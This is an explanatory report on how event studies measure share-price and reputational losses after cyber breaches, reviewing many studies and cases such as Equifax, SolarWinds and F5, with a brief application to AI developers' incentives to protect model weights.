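# Stock market and reputational penalties for cyber breaches as a measure of private incentives

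## Private incentives, breach penalties and how an event study works

A cyber breach is an intrusion or leak in which someone gains unauthorized access to a company's systems or data. In a confidentiality breach, the intruder copies or exposes information while the company's systems keep running. An availability attack, such as ransomware, stops the systems from working. Either way, the company usually pays for investigators, lawyers and repairs, and it may also lose customers, pay fines, borrow on worse terms or replace its executives. If its shares trade on a stock exchange, investors assess these consequences within hours or days, and the share price moves. Since the early 2000s, economists have used that movement to estimate what a breach costs the company.

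The estimate matters because a profit-seeking company decides how much security to buy based on its own losses. It keeps spending as long as another dollar of security saves it more than a dollar of expected loss. It doesn't count losses that fall on other people unless something such as a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers turns them into losses for the company.

### Private cost and social cost

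A tenant in an upstairs flat has a washing machine with an old hose. If the hose bursts, the tenant will have to replace $500 of flooring, and the neighbour below will need $4,000 of ceiling repairs. The private cost is $500, the part of the harm that falls on the person who could have prevented it. The social cost is $4,500, the whole harm regardless of who bears it. The $4,000 difference is an externality.

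Suppose the hose has a one in ten chance of bursting this year and a new one costs $100. Replacing it would save the tenant an expected $50 and the two households together an expected $450, so a tenant who thinks only of money leaves the old hose in place. If the lease makes the tenant pay for the ceiling, the tenant internalizes the cost, meaning the tenant bears it and so has a reason to prevent it. The new hose is then clearly worth buying.

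A retailer that stores card numbers is in much the same position. It pays for its own clean-up, while its customers deal with fraud and their banks issue new cards. The Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's economics office, estimated in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such activity cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. It argued that externalities lead companies to "rational underinvestment" in security. This can happen even when managers are informed and careful, so better information about their own risks would not cure it. The Council also considered the theft of personal data about customers and employees to be mainly an externality, for which investors do not punish the company very much.

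When a customer leaves for a rival, the breached company loses a sale, but society may lose nothing because the rival makes the sale instead. Such losses can cancel out in the total for society, but they still give the company a reason to pay for security. That incentive depends on both the chance of a breach and the loss it would cause, and a breach that nobody discovers doesn't damage the company's reputation.

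The same question now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. An AI model consists largely of its model weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer computes by training on large amounts of data. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but the weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without the monitoring and limits the developer applies to its customers. Weight theft, the unauthorized copying of unreleased weights, is a confidentiality breach in which the developer still has its model and can still sell access to it.

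The developer loses exclusive use of the model. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that when intellectual property is stolen, the victim loses its monopoly on its findings, its expected revenues fall, and it may never learn of the theft. The theft can also harm other people, for instance if the thief uses the model to commit fraud or break into computers. If those harms are large compared with the developer's own loss, a developer acting only in its own interest will protect the files less well than the public would want. Judging whether they are requires some measure of what breaches cost the companies that suffer them.

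### How an event study works

Some costs of a breach, such as investigators' fees and notifying customers, are fairly easy to find, but the Council of Economic Advisers placed reputational damage, lost strategic information and lost intellectual property among the hardest to quantify. Share prices offer a way to estimate these costs together. A share price is what investors will pay for a claim on the company's present assets and all its future cash flows, so a fall in the price on bad news should reflect every cost that they foresee, including those not yet recorded in the company's accounts.

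Share prices move every day for many reasons. An event study is a method for separating the effect of a piece of news from the rest. The method dates back to at least 1933, when James Dolley examined price changes around 95 stock splits, and it took roughly its present form in the late 1960s. The standard guide is MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997). In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues trace the method's first use on cyberattacks to a 2003 study by Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou.

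The researcher first fixes the event date. Ekkayokkaya (2023) stresses in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* that this is the day the market first learns the news. For a breach, it may fall weeks or months after the intrusion. The researcher then sets an event window, the days around this date over which to measure the reaction. The window normally covers at least the day of the news and the day after, because companies often make announcements after the exchange has closed. Some researchers include the day before in case the news leaked.

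Next comes a benchmark for what the share would have done without the news. The researcher takes an estimation period, usually some months of trading that end before the event window opens, and fits the market model to it:

R = a + bRm + e

R is the share's return on a given day (the percentage change in its price, plus any dividend), and Rm is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The share's average return on a day when the market does not move is a, and b measures how strongly the share responds to the market. If b is 1.2, a 1% rise in the index goes with a 1.2% rise in the share, on average. The last term, e, is the part of that day's return that the market does not explain. Ordinary least squares, the usual method, picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared e's. MacKinlay mentions 120 days as a possible estimation period and uses 250 in an example. The estimation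 period excludes the event window so that the reaction to the news does not distort the estimates of a and b.

For each day in the event window the researcher then computes the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return that the model predicts from the market's movement that day:

abnormal return = R − (a + bRm)

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window. Multiplying the CAR by the company's market value before the news converts it to dollars.

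For example, a hypothetical company worth $50 billion announces a breach. Data from its estimation period give a = 0 and b = 1.2, and the event window is three days long.

| Day | Market return | Predicted share return | Actual share return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | +0.5% | +0.60% | −2.0% | −2.60% |
| Next day | −1.0% | −1.20% | −1.5% | −0.30% |
| Day after that | +0.2% | +0.24% | +0.8% | +0.56% |

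The CAR is −2.34%, or a loss of $1.17 billion. Most of the second day's fall had nothing to do with the breach, because the whole market was down and this share tends to move more than the market. On the announcement day, the share would have been expected to rise without the breach, so the damage is larger than the 2% fall that a newspaper would report.

A cruder version of the method skips the estimation period and subtracts the market's return from the share's, which assumes that a = 0 and b = 1 for every company. In the invented case it gives −2.4%, or $1.2 billion, which is close enough. The error would be larger for a share with a b of 2 on a day when the market fell 3%. The predicted fall is 6%, but simple subtraction would count half of that as damage from the breach. MacKinlay recommends the shortcut only where there is no usable estimation period, for instance when a company has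 just listed its shares. The Council of Economic Advisers used it anyway and called it the "market model", a name also used for the full method, so figures under that name can come from either calculation.

### Telling a reaction from noise

A CAR of −2.34% might still be due to chance. The usual check is the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance alone. If the news had no effect, a t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 would occur roughly one time in twenty.

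Suppose the invented company's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day. Random movements partly cancel out over three days, so the standard error of the CAR is 1.5% times the square root of three, or about 2.6%. The t-statistic is −0.9, so an apparent loss of more than a billion dollars is not statistically unusual for this share over three days.

Researchers therefore average over many events. With 100 such companies and an average CAR of the same size, the standard error shrinks by a factor of ten and the t-statistic becomes −9. In MacKinlay's study of quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies, the average abnormal return on the day of 238 disappointing announcements was only −0.68%, but the t-statistic was −6.9. Researchers also prefer short event windows, because each extra day raises the standard error and adds no information if investors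 have already absorbed the news.

The calculation assumes that the companies' abnormal returns are independent of one another and no more volatile than usual. Maréchal and colleagues think breaches violate these assumptions often enough to make ordinary t-statistics misleading.

Averaging does not help if the event windows are full of other news, so much of the work is in choosing the cases. The Council of Economic Advisers dropped any breach announced within seven days of the company's quarterly earnings. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, went further in their study of penalties that British financial regulators imposed between 2001 and 2011. They started with 83 cases and discarded 28 in which the news had leaked beforehand, 7 in which the regulator had not stated the compensation due, 3 in which the company had changed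 hands and 5 that coincided with unrelated news. The remaining sample of 40 is cleaner, but small enough that a few companies can sway the average.

### Reputation as a remainder

A CAR measures the whole loss that investors expect. The reputational penalty is the part of that loss that arises because customers, lenders or partners now deal with the company on worse terms. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the direct costs they can identify, which are fines, legal bills and repair costs, from the whole loss. In the invented case, if investors expect direct costs of $300 million, subtracting them from the $1.17 billion loss leaves about $870 million.

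Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) set out the method in detail for accounting fraud in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*. They tracked 585 American companies that federal authorities had pursued for misstating their accounts. For the 384 with sufficient data, fines and shareholder lawsuits explained about 9% of the combined fall in value. Another 25% or so came from correcting share prices that the false accounts had inflated. They attributed the remaining two-thirds to damaged reputations.

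Subtracting fines in this way is difficult because the share price falls when the news breaks, while the fine may come years later. Karpoff and colleagues therefore assumed that investors predict fines correctly on average, and used the eventual fines in place of the expected ones. Armour and colleagues didn't need this assumption for the British cases, because the regulators announced the misconduct and the penalty together. They found an average fall in value of 1.68%, of which fines and compensation accounted for 0.27 percentage points, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41%.

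The study also divided the cases by victim. The reputational loss averaged 2.31% when a company had wronged its own customers or investors. It was undetectable when the victims did no business with the company, as in failures to guard against money laundering, although the fines were, if anything, a little larger. Only 14 cases fell into that second group, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But the pattern makes economic sense, because customers who learn that a company has cheated other customers expect worse treatment themselves and change the terms on which they deal with it, whereas they learn little about their own prospects from harm to strangers. If this holds for breaches, reputation will lead a company to internalize some of the harm to the people it trades with but hardly any of the harm to everyone else.

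For cyberattacks, the remainder can look very large. Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, applied the method to 75 attacks and found that out-of-pocket costs explained only about 1% of the lost market value. That share is biased downward. They chose the 75 attacks because the share price had fallen, which builds in large losses, and they had cost figures for only 21 of them and counted the rest as zero. Among those 21, costs explained closer to 7% of the loss. In the published article, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) say more cautiously that when attackers take personal financial information, the loss to shareholders is "much larger than the attack's out-of-pocket costs".

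A remainder can also include losses that aren't reputational in the ordinary sense. Karpoff and colleagues count the cost of new internal controls and of managers' diverted time as part of the reputational loss. After a theft of trade secrets or model weights, the remainder would also include the value of the lost exclusivity, which is unrelated to trust in the company. This hardly matters for measuring incentives, because the owners bear the whole loss, but it means that a large remainder doesn't prove that customers punish bad security.

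Event studies assume that prices quickly reflect expected losses. If investors take months to understand a breach, a three-day event window will miss most of the private cost, and if they panic, it will overstate that cost. Two measures of the same breach can differ widely, as they did for the American retailer Target. In December 2013 Target disclosed a breach that turned out to have exposed the personal information of 70 million customers. Its shares fell 2.2% on the day of the disclosure, according to Kamiya and colleagues, a loss of $890 million before any adjustment for the market. *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the direct costs at $292 million, which would leave about $600 million of the loss beyond direct costs. But Target's earnings before interest and taxes then fell by $1.58 billion in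 a single year, from $5.52 billion to $3.94 billion. The share price gave a fair measure of what the breach cost Target only if much of that fall had other causes. Otherwise, investors badly underestimated the breach on the day.

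## How stock prices react to breaches in general

Target's 2.2% fall was larger than usual. Studies that pool dozens or hundreds of breaches mostly find that the average company loses less than 1% of its value in the first few days. Their estimates range from roughly zero to −3%, and much of the difference comes from which breaches the researchers counted and what they compared the shares with.

### The first studies

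*Is Ransomware an Economically Distinct Attack Type?*, by Gurjar, Manatova and colleagues, lists the main early studies, which used small samples. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) studied 43 breaches that newspapers reported between 1995 and 2000. The average three-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was −1.9%, which was not statistically significant. For breaches in which intruders had reached confidential data, it was −5.4% and highly significant. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found an average loss of 2.1% over two days for 66 breaches between 1998 and 2000. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a loss of 0.6% on the day of the announcement for 79 privacy breaches between 1999 and 2006.

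In other early work, Ko and Dorantes detected no significant fall in share prices after 19 breaches, and the average reaction to 186 announcements of computer viruses was slightly positive. Attacks that flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working lowered the share prices of online retailers but not those of companies that did little business on the internet.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found a significant average loss in stock value over a three-day event window around breaches. The loss was much smaller after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 than before, which they attributed to a change in investors' attitudes.

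Changes in the law may also have contributed. When companies could keep breaches quiet, the ones that became public were probably more serious. Laws that require companies to notify customers add many minor breaches to the sample, which lowers the average loss even if investors react to any given breach as they did before. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore warns against comparing samples from different disclosure regimes.

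### A larger sample of data thefts

Kamiya and colleagues took their cases from a database kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American consumer group. They selected those from 2005 to 2017 in which an outsider used hacking or malware to take personal information from a company. They checked each date against newswires because they suspected that wrong dates explained why some earlier studies had found no reaction. Their sample contained 307 attacks on 224 companies, and they used 165 of the attacks in the main share-price analysis.

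The average cumulative abnormal return was −0.84% over the three days from the day before the news to the day after it, and −1.10% over five days. The median three-day loss was only 0.52%, so a minority of bad cases pulled the average down. The dollar figures in the study imply that the average company was worth about $59 billion, so a loss of 0.84% is roughly $500 million.

In 118 of the 165 attacks, the intruders took financial information such as payment card or Social Security numbers. These companies lost 1.09% on average over three days. The other 47 lost 0.23%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The three-day gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. After Kamiya and colleagues controlled for size, age, profitability, debt and industry, the gap grew to 1.8 percentage points, or about $1.06 billion for the average company, and became significant.

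A second attack within a year was associated with a further loss of 2.5 percentage points. Companies whose boards had paid no attention to risk management lost 4.0 points more than those whose boards had. The evidence for both estimates is weak. They are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for repeated attacks is not significant even at that level in most specifications.

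Rivals' shares fell too, by an average of 0.37% over three days and 0.92% over eleven. Investors may have concluded that similar companies were exposed to similar attacks or would have to spend more on security. These losses are an externality because they fall on the shareholders of other companies.

### Studies that find little

Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) examined 827 breach disclosures by 417 American companies, about five times as many events as Kamiya and colleagues, and found an average loss of less than 0.3%. In *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues suggest that the figure may be small because Richardson, Smith and Watson compared each breached company with a similar company that had not reported a breach. Most researchers use a broad index instead. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007) also used comparison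 companies and found no significant loss.

The choice of comparison company can matter because rivals' shares also fall on news of a breach. If the breached company's shares lose 0.84% and the rival used for comparison loses 0.37%, the measured loss is only 0.47%. This understates the private cost to the breached company's owners, who are still 0.84% poorer. But if unrelated industry news lowered both companies' shares by 0.37%, then 0.47% is the right figure.

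Two other American studies point to modest losses. Maréchal and colleagues report that Johnson, Kang and Lawson (2017) found an average reaction of −0.37%, with larger falls after payment card fraud, and that Hilary, Segal and Zhang (2016) found a statistically significant but economically small reaction.

Ford and colleagues studied 45 breaches in Europe from 2017 to 2019. They measured a CAR of −75% over three days for Travelex, a currency-exchange business that later became insolvent and blamed both the attack and the Covid-19 pandemic. After they removed Travelex from the sample, the remaining 44 companies gained an average of 0.1% between the day of the news and two days later, which could easily be due to chance.

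Putting Travelex back in the sample would move the average to about −1.6%. A company deciding how much to spend on security should account for a small chance of ruin, so excluding the worst case leaves out part of its incentive. But including it makes the whole estimate depend on one company that was also about to be hit by the COVID-19 pandemic. There is no statistical rule for choosing between the two, and a sample of 45 is too small to show how often such disasters happen.

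### Recent samples

Maréchal and colleagues filtered 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Their main estimate is a three-day CAR of −0.89%, measured against each share's own average return with no adjustment for market movements. The estimate is −0.74% with a three-factor model. This model adjusts for the market's return and for the differences in returns between small and large companies and between companies with low and high share prices relative to book value. Neither estimate is statistically significant after their corrections to the usual tests.

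*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) found a much smaller effect over the same years. Across 776 incidents at American companies, the average fall was 0.15% on the day of the news and 0.30% over three days. The data came from RepRisk, a firm that scans more than 150,000 news sources for reports of corporate misconduct and accidents. RepRisk put 758 of the 776 incidents in its lowest severity class, so the average mostly reflects minor events.

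Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali estimate a loss of $619 million per incident by multiplying the three-day figure by the companies' average market value of $206 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because a few giant companies account for much of that average and their shares barely moved. Among incidents that reached major news outlets, the larger companies in the sample lost only 0.06% of their value, while the smaller ones lost 0.79%.

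Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *HACKED*, used RepRisk data on 1,716 cyberattacks and privacy violations worldwide between 2011 and 2022. They estimate that returns were 0.24% below normal on the day of the news and the day after. As a check, they repeated the calculation for the same companies on dates six months later, when there had been no attack, and found no effect.

Gurjar and colleagues studied only ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Across 44 attacks between 2016 and 2024, the average CAR was −0.16% over three days, which is not significant, and +1.88% over eleven days. They had expected a clear fall because the company itself bears the cost of the ransom and the lost business.

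Averages varied widely by sector. Over three days, manufacturers lost 1.98% while consumer businesses gained 1.10%. Technology and communications companies lost 0.26% over three days but gained 6.86% over eleven. Ransomware did not cause that gain, and Gurjar and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect the general rise of technology shares. If unrelated movements can produce a gain that large in this sample, they could also produce a false loss. The results are still some evidence against a large average penalty for ransomware.

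### Breaches that companies must report

Since 2023, researchers have had a more clearly defined set of events to study. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the form public companies use to tell investors about important developments between regular reports. Item 1.05 requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

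An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the overall picture of the company. The rule covers availability attacks as well as confidentiality breaches. The four-day filing period starts when the company decides the incident is material, which may be well after the intrusion, and the news may already be public before the filing. If the first filing lacks some details, the company files an amendment. The SEC's website carries a joint petition to rescind the requirement.

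*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers all 54 filings made under Item 1.05 up to 12 November 2025, by 36 companies. The shares fell by an average of 3.07% between the close on the day before the filing and the close five trading days after it. That is several times the loss in most other studies, as one would expect if companies file only when the damage is serious.

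But the average decline came entirely from smaller companies. Shares fell an average of 7.49% in the 24 filings by companies worth less than $2 billion and rose 0.43% in the 29 filings by larger companies. Block also did not adjust the returns for market movements.

Some of the 54 filings are also updates to earlier filings on the same incident. Block treats the three filings by Key Tronic, an electronics manufacturer, as three incidents. Ostertág and Stanek's *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* lists all three under one report date, 6 May 2024, although the company filed them in May, June and August. Counting updates as separate events makes the sample look larger than it is, and the later filings may contain little news.

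Ostertág and Stanek studied 48 of these filings, up to June 2025, and found that share prices had fallen by an average of 3.09% after five days, 4.40% after ten and 2.73% after twenty. The shares trailed funds that track their sectors by 3.12%, 4.93% and 4.20% over the same periods, so market movements do not explain the losses.

A few collapsing companies explain a large part of these falls. Meta Materials and iLearningEngines both filed for bankruptcy shortly after reporting an incident, and Ostertág and Stanek did not think the breach directly caused the plunge in Meta Materials' shares. After the four filings by industrial companies, shares fell by an average of 21% in five days. The average five-day change after the other filings was −1.4%. Large companies that report a material breach therefore seem to lose little in the first week, while the evidence on small ones consists of about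 two dozen filings, some from companies that were already failing.

The table sets out the main estimates. Event windows are in trading days.

| Study | Sample | Period | Event window | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 43 breaches | 1995–2000 | 3 days | −1.9% (not significant) |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 66 breaches | 1998–2000 | 2 days | −2.1% |
| Acquisti and colleagues | 79 privacy breaches | 1999–2006 | 1 day | −0.6% |
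| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 thefts of personal data | 2005–2017 | 3 days | −0.84% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents | 2012–2022 | 3 days | −0.89% (not significant after corrections) |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 incidents | 2012–2022 | 3 days | −0.30% |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716 incidents worldwide | 2011–2022 | 2 days | −0.24% (apparently per day) |
| Ford and colleagues | 44 European breaches, without Travelex | 2017–2019 | 3 days | +0.1% (not significant) |
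| Gurjar and colleagues | 44 ransomware attacks | 2016–2024 | 3 days | −0.16% (not significant) |
| Block | 54 Item 1.05 filings | 2023–2025 | 6 days | −3.07% (raw return) |

### Whether the losses last

A three-day CAR is a fair measure of the private cost only if the shares neither recover nor keep falling afterwards.

The best-known evidence of recovery comes from Akyildirim and colleagues, who report that returns went back to their earlier level about ten days after the news. This may not mean that share prices recovered. Their equation estimates how far a share's daily return differed from normal during a chosen period, so the −0.24% appears to be a daily average, and the two-day loss would be about 0.5%. Even if the share never regained that 0.5%, the loss averaged over 21 trading days would be only about 0.02% a day, which would look like a return to normal.

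For incidents that reached global news outlets, the same study reports −0.08% over one month and −0.05% over three months. If these are also daily averages, they add up to losses of about 1.7% and 3%, which would mean the shares kept falling after the first month.

Other studies show little sign of a rebound in the first two weeks. Kamiya and colleagues found an average loss of 1.10% over both five and eleven days. Maréchal and colleagues found that shares in their sample fell until about the third day after the news, then moved normally without recovering the loss. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found losses of 0.39% over eleven days and 0.19% over 21, but neither figure is statistically significant.

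Their estimates also become less precise over longer periods. Dividing each average by its t-statistic gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points for the day of the news, 0.14 for three days and 0.33 for 21 days. Even with 776 incidents, a lasting loss of 0.3% is therefore hard to tell apart from a full recovery over 21 days.

The problem is far worse over a year. The same figures imply that one company's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of about 1.9% a day. If those returns are independent from day to day, the standard deviation over 250 trading days is about 30%. For the average of 100 companies it is 3%, so a true loss of 3.5% would produce a t-statistic of only −1.2.

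Errors in the benchmark also add up over time. If the estimation period makes a share's normal return look 0.02% a day higher than it is, the false loss is 0.06% over three days, which hardly matters, but 5% over a year. Such errors are likely here. Kamiya and colleagues found that successful attacks tend to hit large, profitable and highly valued companies, and the shares in Maréchal and colleagues' sample had been rising before the news. Companies that have just done unusually well may do worse the next year even without a breach.

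Researchers who study long periods therefore need a control group of companies that had no breach but were similar in size, industry, valuation and recent performance. They usually compound each company's returns to find what an investor who held the share all year would have earned, then subtract the control group's return. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a bad year for retailers.

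Maréchal and colleagues report that Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) measured abnormal returns in this compounded form and found a loss of 3.5% over the year after a breach. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a study that matched breached companies with unaffected ones and found losses of 15% to 18% over twelve months. Losses of that size would be $9 billion to $11 billion for the average company in Kamiya and colleagues' sample, which is hard to reconcile with direct costs that reached only $292 million even at Target.

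A control group cannot correct for differences that the researcher doesn't observe. A badly managed company may neglect security and also make poor business decisions, so its shares would lag those of its matched company even if nobody had hacked it. The 3.5% loss is plausible, since Kamiya and colleagues also found slower sales growth after attacks, but part of it may be due to the kind of company that gets breached rather than to the breach itself.

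### Which breaches cost more

The most consistent finding is that losses depend on what the intruders took. Campbell and colleagues found large losses only when confidential data was involved, and Kamiya and colleagues found them mainly when the data was financial. Maréchal and colleagues estimate that data breaches cost shareholders about 1.3%, with an average loss of $1.9 billion and a median of $105 million. No other type of incident in their sample had a significant effect. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou instead found that breaches threatening the availability of systems were the most damaging in their sample.

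Large companies seem to lose a smaller percentage of their market value after a breach than small companies do. Block found much larger percentage falls at smaller companies, as did Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, which makes sense if the cost of investigating and repairing a breach does not rise in proportion to a company's value. Maréchal and colleagues found only weak evidence of the same pattern, and Kamiya and colleagues found no consistent effect. Akyildirim and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting larger losses for large companies in their introduction and smaller losses for them in their results.

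Studies agree less about sectors. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies in finance, energy and retail lost 0.84 percentage points more than others. Ford and colleagues found almost no reaction in European financial shares. Maréchal and colleagues single out healthcare, with an estimated loss of 5.2%, but their dollar totals imply only about ten healthcare incidents. When they reran the analysis on fewer companies, only data breaches at healthcare companies showed a loss, of about 7%.

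Findings on repeated breaches conflict, even between studies that use the same database. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a three-day loss of 0.79% for a company's first incident and 0.14% for later ones, and argue that investors had already allowed for the risk. Akyildirim and colleagues found a larger loss for repeat incidents (0.29%) than for first ones (0.16%). Companies with many incidents in the news are often very large, so differences between first and later incidents may partly reflect company size.

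Companies with a good reputation for privacy may also lose more after a breach. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies with above-median scores on a commercial rating of privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more after an incident. They suggest that investors had trusted these companies to keep data safe and felt let down. If so, a good reputation for privacy gives a company more reason to prevent breaches.

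It is unclear whether investors have become harsher or more forgiving toward breached companies over time. Akyildirim and colleagues found no significant reaction before 2016 and a negative one in every year after that. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found larger losses after mid-2015, but Maréchal and colleagues found no trend between 2012 and 2022.

### A range to carry forward

An ordinary breach probably costs a large listed company 0.3% to 1% of its market value in the first few days. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events* cites a meta-analysis of 63 studies that found an average loss of 0.95%, close to the upper end of this range. For a company worth $50 billion, the range is $150 million to $500 million. When intruders take customers' financial data, a loss of 1% to 1.5% is more likely. Small companies that report a material incident may lose several percent, though that figure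 is based on few cases. Over a full year, the loss could be close to zero or around 3.5%, and the studies so far are too imprecise to show which.

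## Stock reactions when the attacker is a state or the loss is trade secrets

An ordinary breach costs a large company perhaps 0.3% to 1% of its market value, but that range comes mostly from incidents involving criminals or personal data. Government hackers may want source code, product designs or negotiating plans, and their theft could hurt the company more than the loss of customers' addresses. Investors may also judge the victim differently once they learn the intruder was an intelligence service.

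### Average losses by type of attack

The Council of Economic Advisers tried to separate these cases in its 2018 study. It searched the Thomson Reuters newsfeed for headlines with terms such as "hacking" and "data breach", and found 290 usable incidents at 186 companies between January 2000 and January 2017. The companies had a median value of $12 billion and a mean of $65 billion. The event window ran from the day of the news to seven days later.

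The average cumulative abnormal return was −0.8%, with a t-statistic of −2.35. The average loss was $498 million, but the median was $15 million. Dropping the top and bottom 1% of incidents, about three at each end, reduces the average to $338 million. The median loss is about one-thirtieth of the full-sample average, so much of the incentive to prevent breaches comes from a few very large losses.

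The average CAR was −0.53% for the 131 incidents up to 2013 and −1.01% for the 159 after that. Only the later figure is statistically significant, which the Council took as a sign that investors had come to understand cyberattacks better. But the two averages differ by 0.48 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.73, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Council gave each incident only one label, by searching the headlines for one type of attack at a time. It first took out breaches of personal data, then destructive attacks (there was only one), attacks that flood a website with traffic, malware, and theft of intellectual property. Last, it searched the remaining headlines for references to nation-states or to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea.

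| Category | Incidents | Average CAR |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | 5 | −6.32% |
| Website flooding | 5 | −2.41% |
| Malware | 15 | −2.37% |
| Headline names a state | 14 | −1.11% |
| Fraud | 56 | −0.69% |
| Personal-data breach | 35 | −0.56% |
| Other | 156 | −0.33% |

The average loss from theft of intellectual property was about 11 times the loss from a personal-data breach, though averages of five and 14 incidents are very imprecise.

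The −1.11% is the average for the 14 incidents where the headline attributed the attack to a state and gave few other details, not for all state-attributed attacks. If a headline reported that Chinese hackers had stolen a company's designs, the incident counted as theft of intellectual property, and if they had stolen customer records, it counted as a personal-data breach. If states were behind all five thefts of intellectual property, moving those into the state category would change its average to about −2.5%. The headlines also don't always match the US government's view of who was responsible.

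### Share prices after state-attributed attacks

In some cases, the company disclosed the breach well before anyone officially blamed a state, so we can see which news came with a fall in the share price.

Sony Pictures, Sony Corporation's film and television arm, learned on 24 November 2014 that hackers had taken unreleased films, private emails and employees' Social Security numbers and health records. On 19 December, the FBI blamed North Korea. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, Sony's share price rose during the attack. The studio brought in only 11% of the group's revenue, so even a serious loss there would have had a modest effect on the parent's shares. Employees bore costs of their own, and press reports in March 2015 put the damage at $41 million, with lawsuits still to come.

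The reaction was far larger at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. On 7 September 2017 it announced a breach of more than 140 million personal records. Its shares fell 13.7% on the next trading day and at their lowest were 34.9% below their earlier price. The Council calculated a CAR of −41% over seven days. This is bigger than the fall in the price largely because a CAR adds up daily percentages, each applied to a lower price than the day before.

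Equifax's shares fell by a third before any official attribution of the breach, so the attribution can't have caused the fall. The US government did not publicly blame a state until February 2020, when it indicted four members of the Chinese military. By then the shares had regained their pre-breach price.

Shareholders in other companies also lost money. TransUnion and Experian, the two main rivals, had an average CAR of about −18% over the same seven days, probably because investors expected tighter regulation and more consumers freezing their credit files. Four companies with business links to Equifax lost more than 9% on average. These externalities are many times larger than the 0.37% average fall that Kamiya and colleagues found among rivals after ordinary data thefts.

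SolarWinds, which sells network management software, disclosed in December 2020 that attackers had inserted malicious code into updates of its Orion product installed by thousands of customers. According to the SEC, which later sued the company, its shares fell about 25% over two days and 35% by the end of the month. Press reports blamed Russia from the start, and the US government formally attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021.

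Microsoft's share price showed no visible damage from two attacks attributed to states. In July 2023 the company disclosed that a Chinese group had broken into email accounts at about 25 organizations, including US government agencies. In January 2024 it disclosed that a Russian group had read the emails of some of its senior executives. Both times the shares reached a record high within about a week, while investors were enthusiastic about the company's AI products. The breaches may still have been costly. Microsoft was worth more than $2 trillion, so a $1 billion loss would have lowered the share price by less than 0.05%, far too little to detect.

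F5, whose BIG-IP products manage and secure network traffic, discovered a breach on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October. It said a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had taken part of BIG-IP's source code and details of flaws that F5 was still fixing. *F5 stock falls after disclosure of nation-state cyberattack* (2025) reported that the stock fell 5% that day, while Hejl (2025), in *Why F5 (FFIV) Stock Is Trading Lower Today*, put the fall at 3.9% that afternoon. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that a senior American official warned the same day of potentially "catastrophic" compromises.

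F5 had not named a country, but on 16 October, Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who blamed state-backed hackers from China. F5's shares fell 12% that day and were heading for their worst day since April 2022, according to CNBC's *Cybersecurity firm F5's stock sinks 12% after disclosing nation-state hack* (2025).

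The report about China may have contributed to the second fall, but F5 had already told investors that the attacker was a state, and investors were still working out what the stolen code and the official warnings meant for F5's customers. Later that month, F5 forecast annual revenue below analysts' estimates and warned that the breach would hurt demand. Reuters reported that the shares were down another 10% in after-hours trading. A three-day event window around the disclosure would miss this last fall.

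In these five cases, the fall in share price depended much more on how central the compromised product was to the business than on who the attacker was. Equifax sells personal data, and customers have to trust SolarWinds and F5 to run software inside their networks. Sony and Microsoft had other large businesses to support their share prices.

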